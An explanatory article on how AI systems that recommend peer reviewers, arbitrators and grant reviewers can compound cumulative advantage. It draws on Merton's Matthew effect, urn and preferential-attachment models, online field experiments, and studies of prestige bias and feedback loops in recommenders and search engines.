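# Cumulative advantage when AI recommends experts and gatekeepers

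## What is cumulative advantage, and where does AI choose experts and gatekeepers?

Cumulative advantage means that being chosen once raises a person's chance of being chosen again, beyond what their ability explains. Sociologists developed the idea by studying scientists' careers, and it applies wherever a past success counts as a qualification for the next one. It is now relevant to AI because journals, research funders, arbitration bodies and employers use AI systems to suggest whom to appoint.

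A journal editor at Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, can search for peer reviewers with a tool called *Reviewer Finder*. The editor enters a manuscript's title, authors' names, abstract and some keywords, and the tool lists researchers from Web of Science, a large index of publications. It ranks highest the people whose published work closely resembles that of the manuscript's authors. It also flags likely conflicts of interest, such as joint papers or a shared employer, and the editor decides whom to invite. Such recommendations are now routine. *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026), a press release, reports that the company's Peer Reviewer Recommender made more than 400,000 recommendations in 2025.

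A recommender is a system that ranks or names candidates for someone else to choose from. A gatekeeper is a person whose decisions open or close opportunities for others, such as a peer reviewer, arbitrator, grant panel member or recruiter. The editor is also a gatekeeper, so in this case one gatekeeper uses a recommender to find another.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® Launches AAAi Panelist Search with AI Technology* (2024), its case managers use generative AI to search the roster of arbitrators. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses software to match reviewers to grant proposals. UKRI, the British public research funder, is more cautious. Under measures that began in October 2026, it will first run AI on past applications and compare the results with its own decisions. Employers also use software to rank job applicants.

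### Merton's idea

The American sociologist Robert Merton called this process in science the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton admitted again that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been a coauthor of the first paper.

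Merton argued that scientific credit brings further advantages. Honoured scientists get better facilities, and centres of proven excellence get far more money than centres that have yet to make their mark. The established centres' prestige then attracts a disproportionate share of promising students. He called this the principle of cumulative advantage. In the 1988 paper, he wrote that the resulting gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes", and warned against extending a local trend indefinitely.

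Cumulative advantage is a causal process in which a person's later successes would have been less likely if an early one had gone to someone else. Unequal outcomes alone do not show that this happened. Merton reported that six American universities, which awarded 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, had trained 69 percent of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. That fits cumulative advantage, but it would also fit a world in which the six simply admitted the ablest students. Following people over time does not settle the matter either. In *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) proved that for any model in which success comes from fixed talent and luck, there is a model without talent in which luck and earlier results produce exactly the same pattern of records.

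Bias is also different from cumulative advantage. An editor who passes over a good reviewer because she works at an obscure university has made a biased decision, but her disadvantage accumulates only if missing that invitation makes her less likely to get the next one. Cumulative advantage can also start without bias, when someone gets an early invitation by chance and it makes later ones more likely.

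### How choosing a gatekeeper differs from recommending a song

Popular items also tend to become more popular on the familiar recommenders for music, films and shopping, but a streaming service can offer a listener hundreds of songs in a week. A journal wants two or three reviewers for a paper, and a tribunal usually has one or three arbitrators. With so few places, a slight difference in rank can decide whether a candidate is chosen at all. Merton's example of such scarcity was the French Academy, which limited itself to forty members and so left Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust in what he called the "41st chair". He attributed most such exclusions to the fixed number of places, and only some to bad judgment.

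Being chosen is also a credential. An arbitrator who has sat on ten tribunals can list them, and the next party seeking an arbitrator will probably read the list as evidence of competence. Merton suggested that scientific standing works like a ratchet, in that people who have reached a certain eminence seldom fall far below it.

Unlike a song, a chosen person goes on to judge others, and so can affect who is available to be chosen later. A reviewer's verdict affects which papers are published, and a tool like Reviewer Finder searches published papers when another editor needs a name.

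Unlike a song, which any number of people can play, a reviewer can read only so many manuscripts, so some invitations have to go further down the list, which helps newcomers. The Swiss foundation's matching software also includes rules that balance reviewers' workloads. Human capacity therefore sets some limit on concentration, though that limit may be high for work that takes little time or pays well.

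### From the pool to the new record

A selection starts with a pool, the set of people the system can consider. Amado Olivo, Petrecca and Kerzendorf (2026), in *Retrieve-then-Disambiguate*, point out that the reviewer-assignment systems now in use rank people within a pool fixed in advance. These systems never score anyone outside the pool.

The system then searches the pool for people who seem relevant to the case. Amado Olivo and colleagues built an open-source alternative that searches almost five million astronomy and physics papers instead of a fixed pool, then works out which authors are which. They tested it on 500 papers by checking how many of the researchers cited in each paper it found. It found about 45 percent when it retrieved the 500 most similar earlier papers and 79 percent when it retrieved 10,000, so the depth of the search had a large effect on who was considered. The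 test is less informative about beginners, because the team chose only papers whose first authors had at least twenty linked publications. The shallower search recovered 68 percent of these established first authors.

The system then scores each candidate, perhaps by how closely the candidate's work resembles the case, how often others have cited it, or how likely the candidate is to succeed. The score can reflect prestige cues, which are visible signs of standing such as a famous name, an elite institution or a citation count. People relied on these cues long before computers did. Merton's explanation was that there is too much to read, and a known name helps a reader decide where to start. He also retold a story in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a manuscript that was missing the name of its author, the physicist Lord Rayleigh, then found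 merit in it after learning he had written it. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees behaved this way.

The candidates with the highest scores make up the shortlist, usually after the system or its staff have removed people with conflicts of interest, and a person chooses from it. The review then arrives or doesn't, the tribunal reaches its decision, or the funded project works or fails. The appointment enters a CV or database, which the next search may use. Nobody observes what the people left off the shortlist would have done.

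### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of system ranks people by a count, such as citations or past appointments. In 2021 the computer scientist Lisette Espín-Noboa used Google Scholar, which ranks researchers by citations, to look for keynote speakers for a workshop. She told Computer Weekly, in *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, that citations are a biased measure and that she went through page after page of men. Her colleague Daniele Barolo explained that people at the top of the list are more likely to be read and therefore cited, which keeps them at the top.

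Text-matching tools like Reviewer Finder rank by resemblance instead of volume, but they still need publications to compare. The Swiss foundation ran into this limit, according to the handbook *Funding by Algorithm*. It compared the five reviewers its best system suggested with those humans had picked, and reported an accuracy of 92 percent in the life sciences and 68 percent in the social sciences and humanities, where researchers write more books and publish more often in languages other than English. Accuracy here means agreement with the human choice, so a system could score perfectly and still reproduce whatever favouritism the humans had.

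A second kind applies supervised learning to past decisions. Developers give a program many earlier cases with their results, and the program fits a rule that predicts the result of a new case. *OmniReview* (2026), a dataset and recommender for peer review, links review records from the publisher Frontiers to about 2.3 million candidate profiles. Only 150,287 of the candidates, roughly one in fifteen, had a recorded review. OmniReview's developers treat past assignments as a stand-in for suitability and acknowledge that people with incomplete publication records may be underrepresented.

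However, a model can learn from past proposals without being shown the applicants' reputations. The 'la Caixa' Foundation, a large Spanish charity, trains its models on the text and scores of earlier biomedical proposals to spot the weakest new ones, and it removes personal data and everything about the team's research background. Two human reviewers must then agree before the foundation rejects a flagged proposal. Removing this information prevents prestige from influencing the models directly, but it may still have an indirect influence, since experienced applicants probably write in a recognisable way.

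The third kind is a language model answering from memory. A language model is a program that generates likely text based on patterns in its training text. Asked for experts in a field, it produces names that fit the request without drawing on a roster, so there is no pool in the ordinary sense and no count that an outsider could inspect. Barolo warned that such models are not databases. When his group asked for researchers whose careers resembled a given scientist's, the answers included people who merely had similar names, and long lists sometimes included scientists who do not exist.

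The fourth kind joins a language model to a search of the web or a database. The system first retrieves pages or profiles, and the model composes its answer from them. This gives the user sources to check, but it also makes the answer depend on who is easy to find. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) found in an audit of physics recommendations that web search tends to narrow exposure.

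### The four links of the loop

A recommender produces cumulative advantage only if four things happen in turn: it favours established candidates, people follow its recommendations, being chosen improves a candidate's record, and that record feeds into the next recommendation. If any step fails, the established candidates' lead may still be unfair, but the recommender is no longer compounding it.

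There is experimental evidence on the first link, although it concerns papers, not people. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 250 research questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the venue, citations, affiliations and authors' h-indices between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. (An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The pick changed in 39.2 percent of cases overall, ranging from 22.4 percent for the steadiest model to 63.2 percent for the least steady. Some of these changes may be noise, since the models ran on default settings, which usually leave some randomness in the answers.

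To test whether the models' picks shift towards prestige, the researchers then inflated the credentials of middling papers. This changed 21.7 percent of picks, and 68.2 percent of those changes went towards a paper of higher standing. Yet the models chose the inflated papers only slightly more often than chance, 27.1 percent of the time compared with the 25.6 percent expected by chance. Prestige cues seem to influence the choice, but the average effect of fake prestige was small.

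The second link depends on the person reading the list. A skewed list changes nothing if the editor would have invited the same three people anyway. When the editor relies on the list, its effect may depend largely on whether they can notice the skew, and the reasons a model gives are a poor guide to whether its list is skewed. When Jinadu and colleagues told the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract, mentions of prestige in the explanations fell from 31.6 to 7.6 percent, but the share of picks that changed with the credentials fell only from 44.2 to 31.4 percent.

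The third link probably varies a lot between settings. A grant pays for staff and equipment, which lead to papers that support the next application. An arbitrator gains a case to cite. A peer reviewer often works anonymously and may gain little that outsiders can see, though the publisher will have a record of who delivered a report.

The fourth link depends on how the system is designed. A citation ranking updates as new citations come in. The 'la Caixa' Foundation retrains its models every year on new data, but proposals rejected at the first stage never receive the full evaluation by three experts, so later models have less to learn from about such proposals. A model that relies only on its training data changes only when its developer trains a new version, and a single appointment may have no effect on it.

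All four links can also occur without software. Many fields still assign reviewers by hand, and Amado Olivo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a minority of researchers did most of the reviewing under that process. An editor who relies on memory also acts as a recommender, choosing from a small pool and strongly favoring people who said yes last time. A skewed list from an AI system is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. The criticism of AI is that it amplifies the advantage of established candidates beyond what they would have had without the recommender.

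## How does choosing people by their record turn small leads into large ones?

Choosing people by their record can turn one lucky appointment into a lasting lead. How far the lead grows depends on how strongly the choice responds to the record, which a small model can show. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally able arbitrators with *a* and *b* past appointments. The next appointment goes to Anna with probability

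a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ)

and otherwise to Ben. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much the record counts. If γ is 0, each choice is a coin toss. If γ is above 0, whoever has more appointments is likelier to get the next one, a growth rule that researchers call preferential attachment.

If both candidates start with one appointment, they are equally likely to get the next. If Anna gets it, she leads 2 to 1. Her chance of getting the following one is then √2/(√2 + 1), or 59 percent, with γ = 0.5. It is 2/3, or 67 percent, with γ = 1, and 4/5, or 80 percent, with γ = 2.

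These chances are fairly close, but they have quite different effects on Anna's share of the appointments, which is now two-thirds. With γ = 1 she can expect two-thirds of the next ones too, so her share has no tendency to rise or fall. With γ = 0.5 she can expect only 59 percent of them, which pulls her share back towards a half. With γ = 2 she can expect 80 percent, which raises her share and therefore her chance of getting later appointments. The formula depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so the same chances apply at 20 to 10 or 200 to 100.

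| γ | Anna's chance of the next appointment when she leads 2 to 1 | Her chance of winning the next ten in a row | Shares in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 3% | Equal |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | Any split is possible |
| 2 | 80% | 59% | One of them gets virtually everything |

### When the chance is proportional to the record

The case γ = 1 is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of how often scientists have rediscovered this family of models, points out that Markov studied the same urn in 1907, sixteen years before Eggenberger and Pólya.

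They also give a short proof that every split is equally likely. After two draws, the urn holds three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black, each with a probability of one-third. If all the splits are equally likely after some number of draws, the drawing rule makes them equally likely after one more. After 100 draws, an even split is therefore no more likely than 100 reds in a row.

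The shares settle down because each new ball changes the mixture less than the one before. They settle at a different level in each run, depending mostly on the early draws. If Anna wins the first appointment, she ends up with the larger share in three out of four runs.

Her record will then look like evidence of talent. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) uses the urn to illustrate this. The urn produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a world in which each person has a fixed chance of success, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A recommender that learned only from such sequences could not tell whether Anna was good or had won a coin toss.

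### When one candidate takes everything

With γ = 2, the winner of the first appointment also wins every later one in about 54 percent of runs. Her chance is 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 and so on, and the later factors are so close to 1 that the product never falls below 0.54. In the remaining runs the other candidate wins at least one later appointment, but from some point on, one of the two still wins every time.

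*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) sketches a proof of this. Each candidate has a separate clock that rings whenever that candidate receives an appointment. With γ = 2, the average wait after the *j*th appointment is 1/j². The average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time. The candidate whose clock does this first receives infinitely many appointments while the other has received only finitely many. With γ = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so neither candidate can shut the other out.

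A monopoly can take a long time to appear, however. Oliveira proved that, with γ = 2, the chance that the trailing candidate still holds a sizeable share after *n* appointments shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. A lead tends to last once the total is large. A candidate with 52 percent of a very large number of appointments will almost certainly never drop back to 51 percent. Few arbitrators or reviewers have careers long enough for these limits to apply exactly, so the third column of the table is probably a better guide to a working life than the fourth.

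### Rankings

So far the choice has been random, with odds that depend on the record. Many recommenders instead sort the candidates, and a busy user may take the top name. The formula approaches sorting by record as γ becomes very large. At 2 to 1, Anna's chance of the next appointment is 97 percent with γ = 5 and 99.9 percent with γ = 10. If the user always picks the top-ranked person, her chance is 100 percent. The coin toss that gave Anna her lead then decides every later appointment, although the ranking and the user favoured her only for her record.

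A selector can be plainly biased but respond only weakly to the record. If γ is 0.5 and prejudice multiplies Anna's odds by 1.5 at every choice, her share would settle at about 69 percent and Ben's at 31. That is unfair to Ben, but the unbiased ranking would have given no further appointments to whoever lost the first toss. The form of a ranking can therefore matter more than its bias, and an audit that looked only for bias in the scores could miss the larger cause of inequality. This depends on γ, because with γ = 1 the same prejudice would slowly push Anna's share towards 100 percent.

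In practice most users see several names and don't always choose the first. This variation acts like a lower γ, as does anything else that keeps a slightly longer record from guaranteeing selection.

### From Yule to Barabási and Albert

The idea that larger groups grow faster was first modeled mathematically in biology. Yule (1925), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, wanted to explain why a few genera contain many species while most contain few. As Simkin and Roychowdhury describe the model, he assumed that every species gives rise to new species at the same rate, so a genus with ten species grows ten times as fast as a genus with one. New genera also appear at a steady rate. Older genera therefore tend to be larger without being better adapted.

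Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, noticed the same lopsided pattern in how often writers use different words and in how many papers scientists publish, and suspected a common mechanism. In his model of a book being written, there is a fixed probability that the next word is new to the book. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier word, and each word's chance is proportional to how often it has already appeared.

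When Simon's model is applied to appointments instead of words, its fixed probability becomes the newcomer share, the fraction of appointments that go to people never appointed before. This share has a large effect on how concentrated appointments become. If one appointment in ten goes to a newcomer, the model implies that in the long run about 8 percent of everyone ever appointed will have ten or more appointments, compared with fewer than 2 percent if half go to newcomers.

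In 1976, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied Simon's model to citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, taking the name "cumulative advantage" from Merton's tradition. He assumed that success raises the chance of further success but that failure has no effect, since nothing happens to a paper when nobody cites it. In his simplest version, each of 1,000 identical urns keeps producing successes until its first failure. Half fail on the first draw, and about ten reach at least 99 successes.

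The Pólya urn is harsher, because each black ball drawn makes red less likely. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* notes that the urn is therefore closer to the full verse in Matthew, in which those who have little also lose it. The urn is probably the better model for gatekeepers too, since a tribunal seat that goes to Anna can't go to Ben.

Price also assumed that publication itself counts as a paper's first success. Without this assumption, a paper's chance of being cited would be strictly proportional to its citations so far, and a new paper would have no chance.

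The physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), applied the same rule to networks such as the web and called it preferential attachment. New pages keep arriving, and each links to existing pages with a probability proportional to the number of links those pages already have. Very highly connected pages practically disappeared when they removed the preference for well-linked pages. When they kept the preference but stopped adding pages, every page eventually became linked to every other.

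In the model, pages that join early gain a large advantage. On average, a page that joined when the network was a hundredth of its current size has ten times as many links as one that has just joined.

All four assumed, mostly for convenience, that growth is proportional to size (γ = 1). The *Structure and function* review calls this the simplest assumption one could make and says there is no clear reason why the relationship should be strictly proportional. In simulations by Barabási and Albert, other values of γ did not produce the power law they were trying to explain. In a power law, very large values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve.

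A power law is weak evidence of preferential attachment, though *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often treat it as evidence. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, point out that the same pattern can arise without any feedback, for example if small differences in talent produce large differences in success. To find out whether success itself causes more success, researchers have to intervene.

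### The same songs in eight worlds

We normally can't rerun history to see whether the same people would become stars again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), solved this by running the same market several times in parallel. On their website, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

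Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads gave the researchers a measure of each song's quality, or at least of its appeal to this audience. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in each world.

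They did this in two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. The sorted column produced more inequality than the grid. It also produced more unpredictability, meaning that a song's market share differed more from one world to another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

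Both times, a ranking based on accurate counts was enough to widen the gaps. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested a false ranking by reversing the popularity order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The analogy with gatekeepers is limited because participants could download as many songs as they liked, and a popular song never ran out. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be much stronger in real cultural markets, where marketing and critics add to it.

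### Early success given at random

Researchers can also isolate the process by giving some people a success they did not earn and watching what happens next. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes four experiments in which Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil did this on real websites.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 projects chosen at random from 200 new ones with no funding. Other people then gave money to 70 percent of the projects that had received this donation and to 39 percent of the rest. The average number of later donations was 2.49 for the first group and 1.11 for the second. On the review site Epinions, the researchers picked 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and gave a random subset a "very helpful" rating. Two weeks later, the reviews in that subset had an average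 of 14.9 further positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4 for the others.

On Wikipedia, the team gave an award to a random subset of 521 highly productive editors. Over the next month, the chosen editors received noticeably more awards from fellow editors than the rest did. The result was weakest on the petition site Change.org, where the team added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Those petitions then attracted an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

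The researchers then varied the size of the gift in another Kickstarter experiment. Some projects got nothing, some got 1 percent of their goal from one donor, and some got 4 percent from four donors. The shares that attracted any later funding were 32, 74 and 87 percent. The first donor more than doubled the share, while the extra three added too little to be statistically significant. Part of this flattening comes from the measure, since a share of 74 percent can't double. Still, the result suggests that a very small start can help a lot. Kang drew that conclusion in the press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), saying that help has much more effect on people who start with very little.

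In the model, returns that shrink as the gift grows look like a γ below 1, at least for larger gifts. Gelastopoulos and colleagues instead stress that the gift multiplied people's later success rate by an amount that stayed mostly stable over time, as proportional feedback predicts. The two readings are compatible, since the first concerns the size of the initial lead and the second how long its effect lasts. Neither supports a γ as high as 2 on these sites.

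In a 2016 follow-up to the petition result, van de Rijt and colleagues posted 400 petitions about economic inequality with 5, 23, 41 or 59 initial signatures each. Petitions with more initial signatures attracted more support, but only about one extra signature for every 150 initial ones. The researchers deliberately excluded ranking by keeping even the highest count, 59, far too low to put a petition on the site's "Popular" list. The tiny effect therefore came only from people seeing a number on a petition they had already found, whereas a recommender affects whether people find a candidate at all.

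Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, report a laboratory experiment that is closer to choosing colleagues than donating or petitioning is. Participants chose whom to trade with, and some could see how potential partners had behaved in earlier exchanges. When they could, equally trustworthy people got unequal amounts of trade, because others preferred a partner with a good record to one with no record.

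Success can also change what people do. In another Wikipedia experiment, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, researchers gave randomly chosen editors a barnstar, an informal award for good work. Twelve of them later received barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the control group. The recipients' median productivity was 60 percent higher than the control group's. Some of their later barnstars may therefore have been for work that the first one encouraged.

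### What the simple model leaves out

Anna and Ben are equally able, but real candidates differ in ability. Such a difference would multiply the odds, just as prejudice does. Suppose Ben is better, and this multiplies his odds by 1.5 at each choice. With γ = 0.5 he would come out well ahead, and with γ = 1 he would eventually get nearly every appointment. With γ = 2, Anna would still win the first appointment and all the later ones in about one run in six, and nobody would learn how Ben would have done. But if ability varies a lot, a good record is evidence of it, and a selector who ignored records would also choose badly.

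The formula also leaves out the limits on people's time. With many candidates and a high γ, those limits would probably produce a small group of very busy people instead of one monopolist.

People also retire, and old appointments lose their value. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a model that Moran published in 1958 for genes in a population of fixed size. It would suit a database of appointments that deletes an old one at random whenever it adds a new one. The deletions make very long records much rarer. If one appointment in ten goes to a newcomer, people with ten appointments outnumber people with a hundred by about 120 to 1 in Simon's model and about 130,000 to 1 in Moran's.

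Under the formula, a newcomer with no appointments has no chance of being chosen for any γ above 0, however able they are. Price avoided this by counting a paper's publication as its first success, and Barabási and Albert gave every new page some links on arrival. The developers of a recommender have to decide how much credit a person with no record starts with. The Kickstarter results suggest that even a small amount could help, but under a strict ranking it would help only if it lifted the newcomer to the top.

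## How can an AI recommender strengthen or weaken that process?

A recommender affects cumulative advantage by changing how strongly each choice depends on the record. It can strengthen the process by sending many users to the same few names, by collecting outcomes only for people who were selected, and by training on choices it influenced. It can weaken the process by finding suitable people whom the user would not otherwise have heard of. The net effect depends on whom users would have chosen without it.

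### A few places at the top

People mostly choose from the top of a list. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) analysed 7 million queries to the search engine AltaVista and found that the chance of a click fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank^1.6. By that rule, the second result gets about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth about one-fortieth.

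Systems that answer in prose often have even fewer places. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Search GPT, which combines a language model with web search, cited a median of three sources per query, while the first page of Google had nine or ten results.

An AI system can also respond to popularity counts much as people do. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapted the experiment with 48 songs in eight worlds. Ten groups of 100 AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers and chose which to read in full. In five of the groups, each agent could also see how many earlier agents had chosen each paper. In those groups, 80 percent of the choices went to about 13 papers on average, compared with 23 in the groups without counts. The order of popularity was nearly the same with and without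 counts, so the counts mainly drew more choices to papers that were popular even without them.

In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five fictitious earlier selections. Later agents chose these papers 60 percent of the time and the others 14 percent of the time. Each group had only ten agents, so five selections was a large head start. Each agent saw the papers in a random order, so their order can't explain the effect.

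Hiding citation counts may not be enough to spread attention. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven language models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors and no citation counts. The models could cite at most ten papers from each set. The most-cited tenth of the pool received between 23 and 30 percent of the citations, depending on the model, whereas random choice would have given it 15.6 percent. Models from three companies largely favored the same papers, so switching models would do little to widen the choice. The same concern applies when many employers share one hiring model. Human experts showed no comparable pattern, but one person did 41 of their 53 tasks, so this result is weak evidence about experts in general.

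### Outcomes only for the people selected

In the model of Anna and Ben, the longer record leads to the next appointment. A recommender that compares success rates instead of record length can also create a lasting lead, because outcomes are seen only for the people who were selected. This gap in the data is called selective labels.

Suppose a funder knows from long experience that established applicants succeed 25 percent of the time. Applicants from an unfamiliar group would succeed 30 percent of the time, but the funder has backed only five of them. The chance that none of the five succeeded is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. The chance that exactly one did is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 36 percent. There is therefore about a 53 percent chance that the group's observed success rate is 0 or 20 percent, lower than that of established applicants.

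A system that always picks the group with the best estimate will then stop funding the better applicants. It gets no further results from them, so its estimate for them stays wrong. For every thousand grants that go to established applicants instead, the funder can expect about 50 fewer successes. The total risk of this happening is higher than 53 percent, because a group that starts well can have a bad run later and fall below 25 percent.

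The opposite mistake, overrating new applicants, tends to correct itself. If the new applicants were worse, with a true success rate of 20 percent, they would still have a 26 percent chance of at least two successes in five. The system would then overrate them and choose more of them, and their failures would bring the estimate down. The errors that last are therefore those that count against people with little data, even if nobody intended to favour established people.

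More data reduces the risk slowly. The chance that the better group's observed rate is below 25 percent is still 24 percent after 20 tries and 11 percent after 100. Real models usually don't treat groups as completely separate, so they can use results for established applicants to make predictions about newcomers, though those results may not apply well to newcomers. Another remedy is an exploration bonus, which gives extra credit to candidates the model is uncertain about.

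*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes feedback loops in which a decision determines what new data become available from those in which it changes a person's features or the outcome. A single grant can do all three, because its result enters the training data, the award goes on the applicant's CV, and the money makes success more likely. The last effect can make a recommender look more accurate than it is, since an applicant who succeeded because of the grant counts as a correct prediction.

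### Training on the recommender's own results

When people follow recommendations, their choices become data for the next version of the system. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop over two years, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. They tested eight recommenders and retrained each every month on data that included choices it had influenced. At each choice, a simulated user either picked from 20 recommended items or chose independently.

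The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 when every item is equally popular and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all the demand. In the shopping simulation, demand generally became more concentrated as users relied more on recommendations. With one recommender, the coefficient was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. The effect was much smaller for music. A simpler recommender that suggested items similar to a user's earlier choices also sent some demand to niche items.

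Concentration increased over time in both simulations, but the increase slowed and seemed to be approaching a limit. Part of the increase would have happened without the recommender, because the simulated users already leaned towards popular items when they chose for themselves.

In the simulation, users' purchases or listening became less varied over time at every level of reliance on recommendations. At the end of the two years, however, users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied purchases or listening than those who relied on them less. An auditor who compared users only once could have wrongly concluded that the loop was broadening their choices.

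Alemohammad and colleagues tested a different kind of feedback by adding papers written by the models to the pool. Over twelve rounds, the models' shared preference neither weakened nor strengthened. However, the test covered only part of a feedback loop, because citations never affected which papers the models saw next and the researchers did not retrain the models. Evidence on remedies is also limited. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, found 24 studies that had tested a remedy in a simulation or a live experiment.

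### The dispute over search engines

Long before language models, researchers debated whether rankings entrench what is already popular. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, especially important ones. In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) feared that this would create a loop in which highly ranked pages attract visitors, some of whom add links that raise the pages further.

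Researchers downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20 percent of pages that started with the most links received more than 70 percent of the new links, and the bottom 60 percent received almost none. This does not show that search engines were responsible, because preferential attachment could produce the same result without them. Pages just below the top 20 percent gained more links, relative to the number they already had, than pages in the top 20 percent.

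Cho and Roy therefore compared two mathematical models. In one, people discover pages only by following links. In the other, they discover pages only through a search engine that lists the most popular first. A new page took 60 times longer to become popular in the second model, though nobody observed such a delay on the real web. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* calls the problem an "entrenchment effect" and argues for making rankings partly random.

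Fortunato and colleagues tested the theory against data on visits. The exponent relating a page's traffic to its number of links plays a similar role to γ in the model of Anna and Ben, as long as pages gain new links in proportion to their visits. If people find pages only by following links, traffic should be proportional to the number of links, which corresponds to γ = 1. If they use a search engine that ranks the whole web by PageRank, the exponent should be about 1.8, or 2.25 using Cho and Roy's figures. Either value would fall in the range where one page eventually gets nearly everything.

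Traffic to 28,164 sites did not fit either prediction. Over part of the range, it grew as the number of links to a site raised to a power of about 0.8, and it levelled off for the most heavily linked sites. Popular sites therefore received less traffic than they would have if people had only followed links. The data came only from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, and they included visits that did not start with a search. They also covered a single point in time, and there was no similar web without search engines to compare them with.

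Fortunato and colleagues explained the result by pointing out that people search for different things and that most queries match only a small part of the web, so an obscure page can come first in a short list. In their model, if a query matches one page in a thousand, the thousand most popular pages all have roughly the same chance of a click. A simulation with a realistic mix of broad and narrow queries closely reproduced the observed traffic. They disagree with Cho and Roy largely about queries, because Cho and Roy's model in effect ranks every page for every search.

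Recent observations of generative search engines such as Search GPT give some support to the more optimistic view. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that 89 percent of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81 to 86 percent for five generative systems. More than 40 percent of the links in Google's AI Overviews did not appear in the top 100 ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found that AI Overviews and Google's Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to retrieve popular sites.

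However, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that generative search engines cited a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and many others only rarely. All of these studies concern websites, which are a loose proxy for people because an obscure site may carry an interview with a very famous scientist.

### When is a request for an expert specific enough?

A request is specific enough when it matches about as many people as the user will seriously consider. Suppose a database ranks 10,000 arbitrators by prestige. A request for an experienced commercial arbitrator might match 5,000 of them, and users would keep seeing the same names at the top. A request for one who reads Danish and knows about undersea power cables might match five, and the user would probably look at all of them. Under the AltaVista rule, the first name on the long list would get about 800,000 times as many clicks as the last,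 compared with only 13 times as many on the short list.

Adding "leading" or "internationally recognised" to a request makes it longer but not necessarily more specific in this sense. These words narrow the list by prestige, which helps the people who were already at the top.

The argument also assumes that popularity is unrelated to whether a page matches a query, which is doubtful when the results are people. A researcher with 200 papers will match more requests than one with five, and someone who has never published on a topic may match none. A more precise request can exclude newcomers completely, for example by asking for someone who has already decided ten similar cases. Specific requests are therefore likely to help little-known specialists more than beginners.

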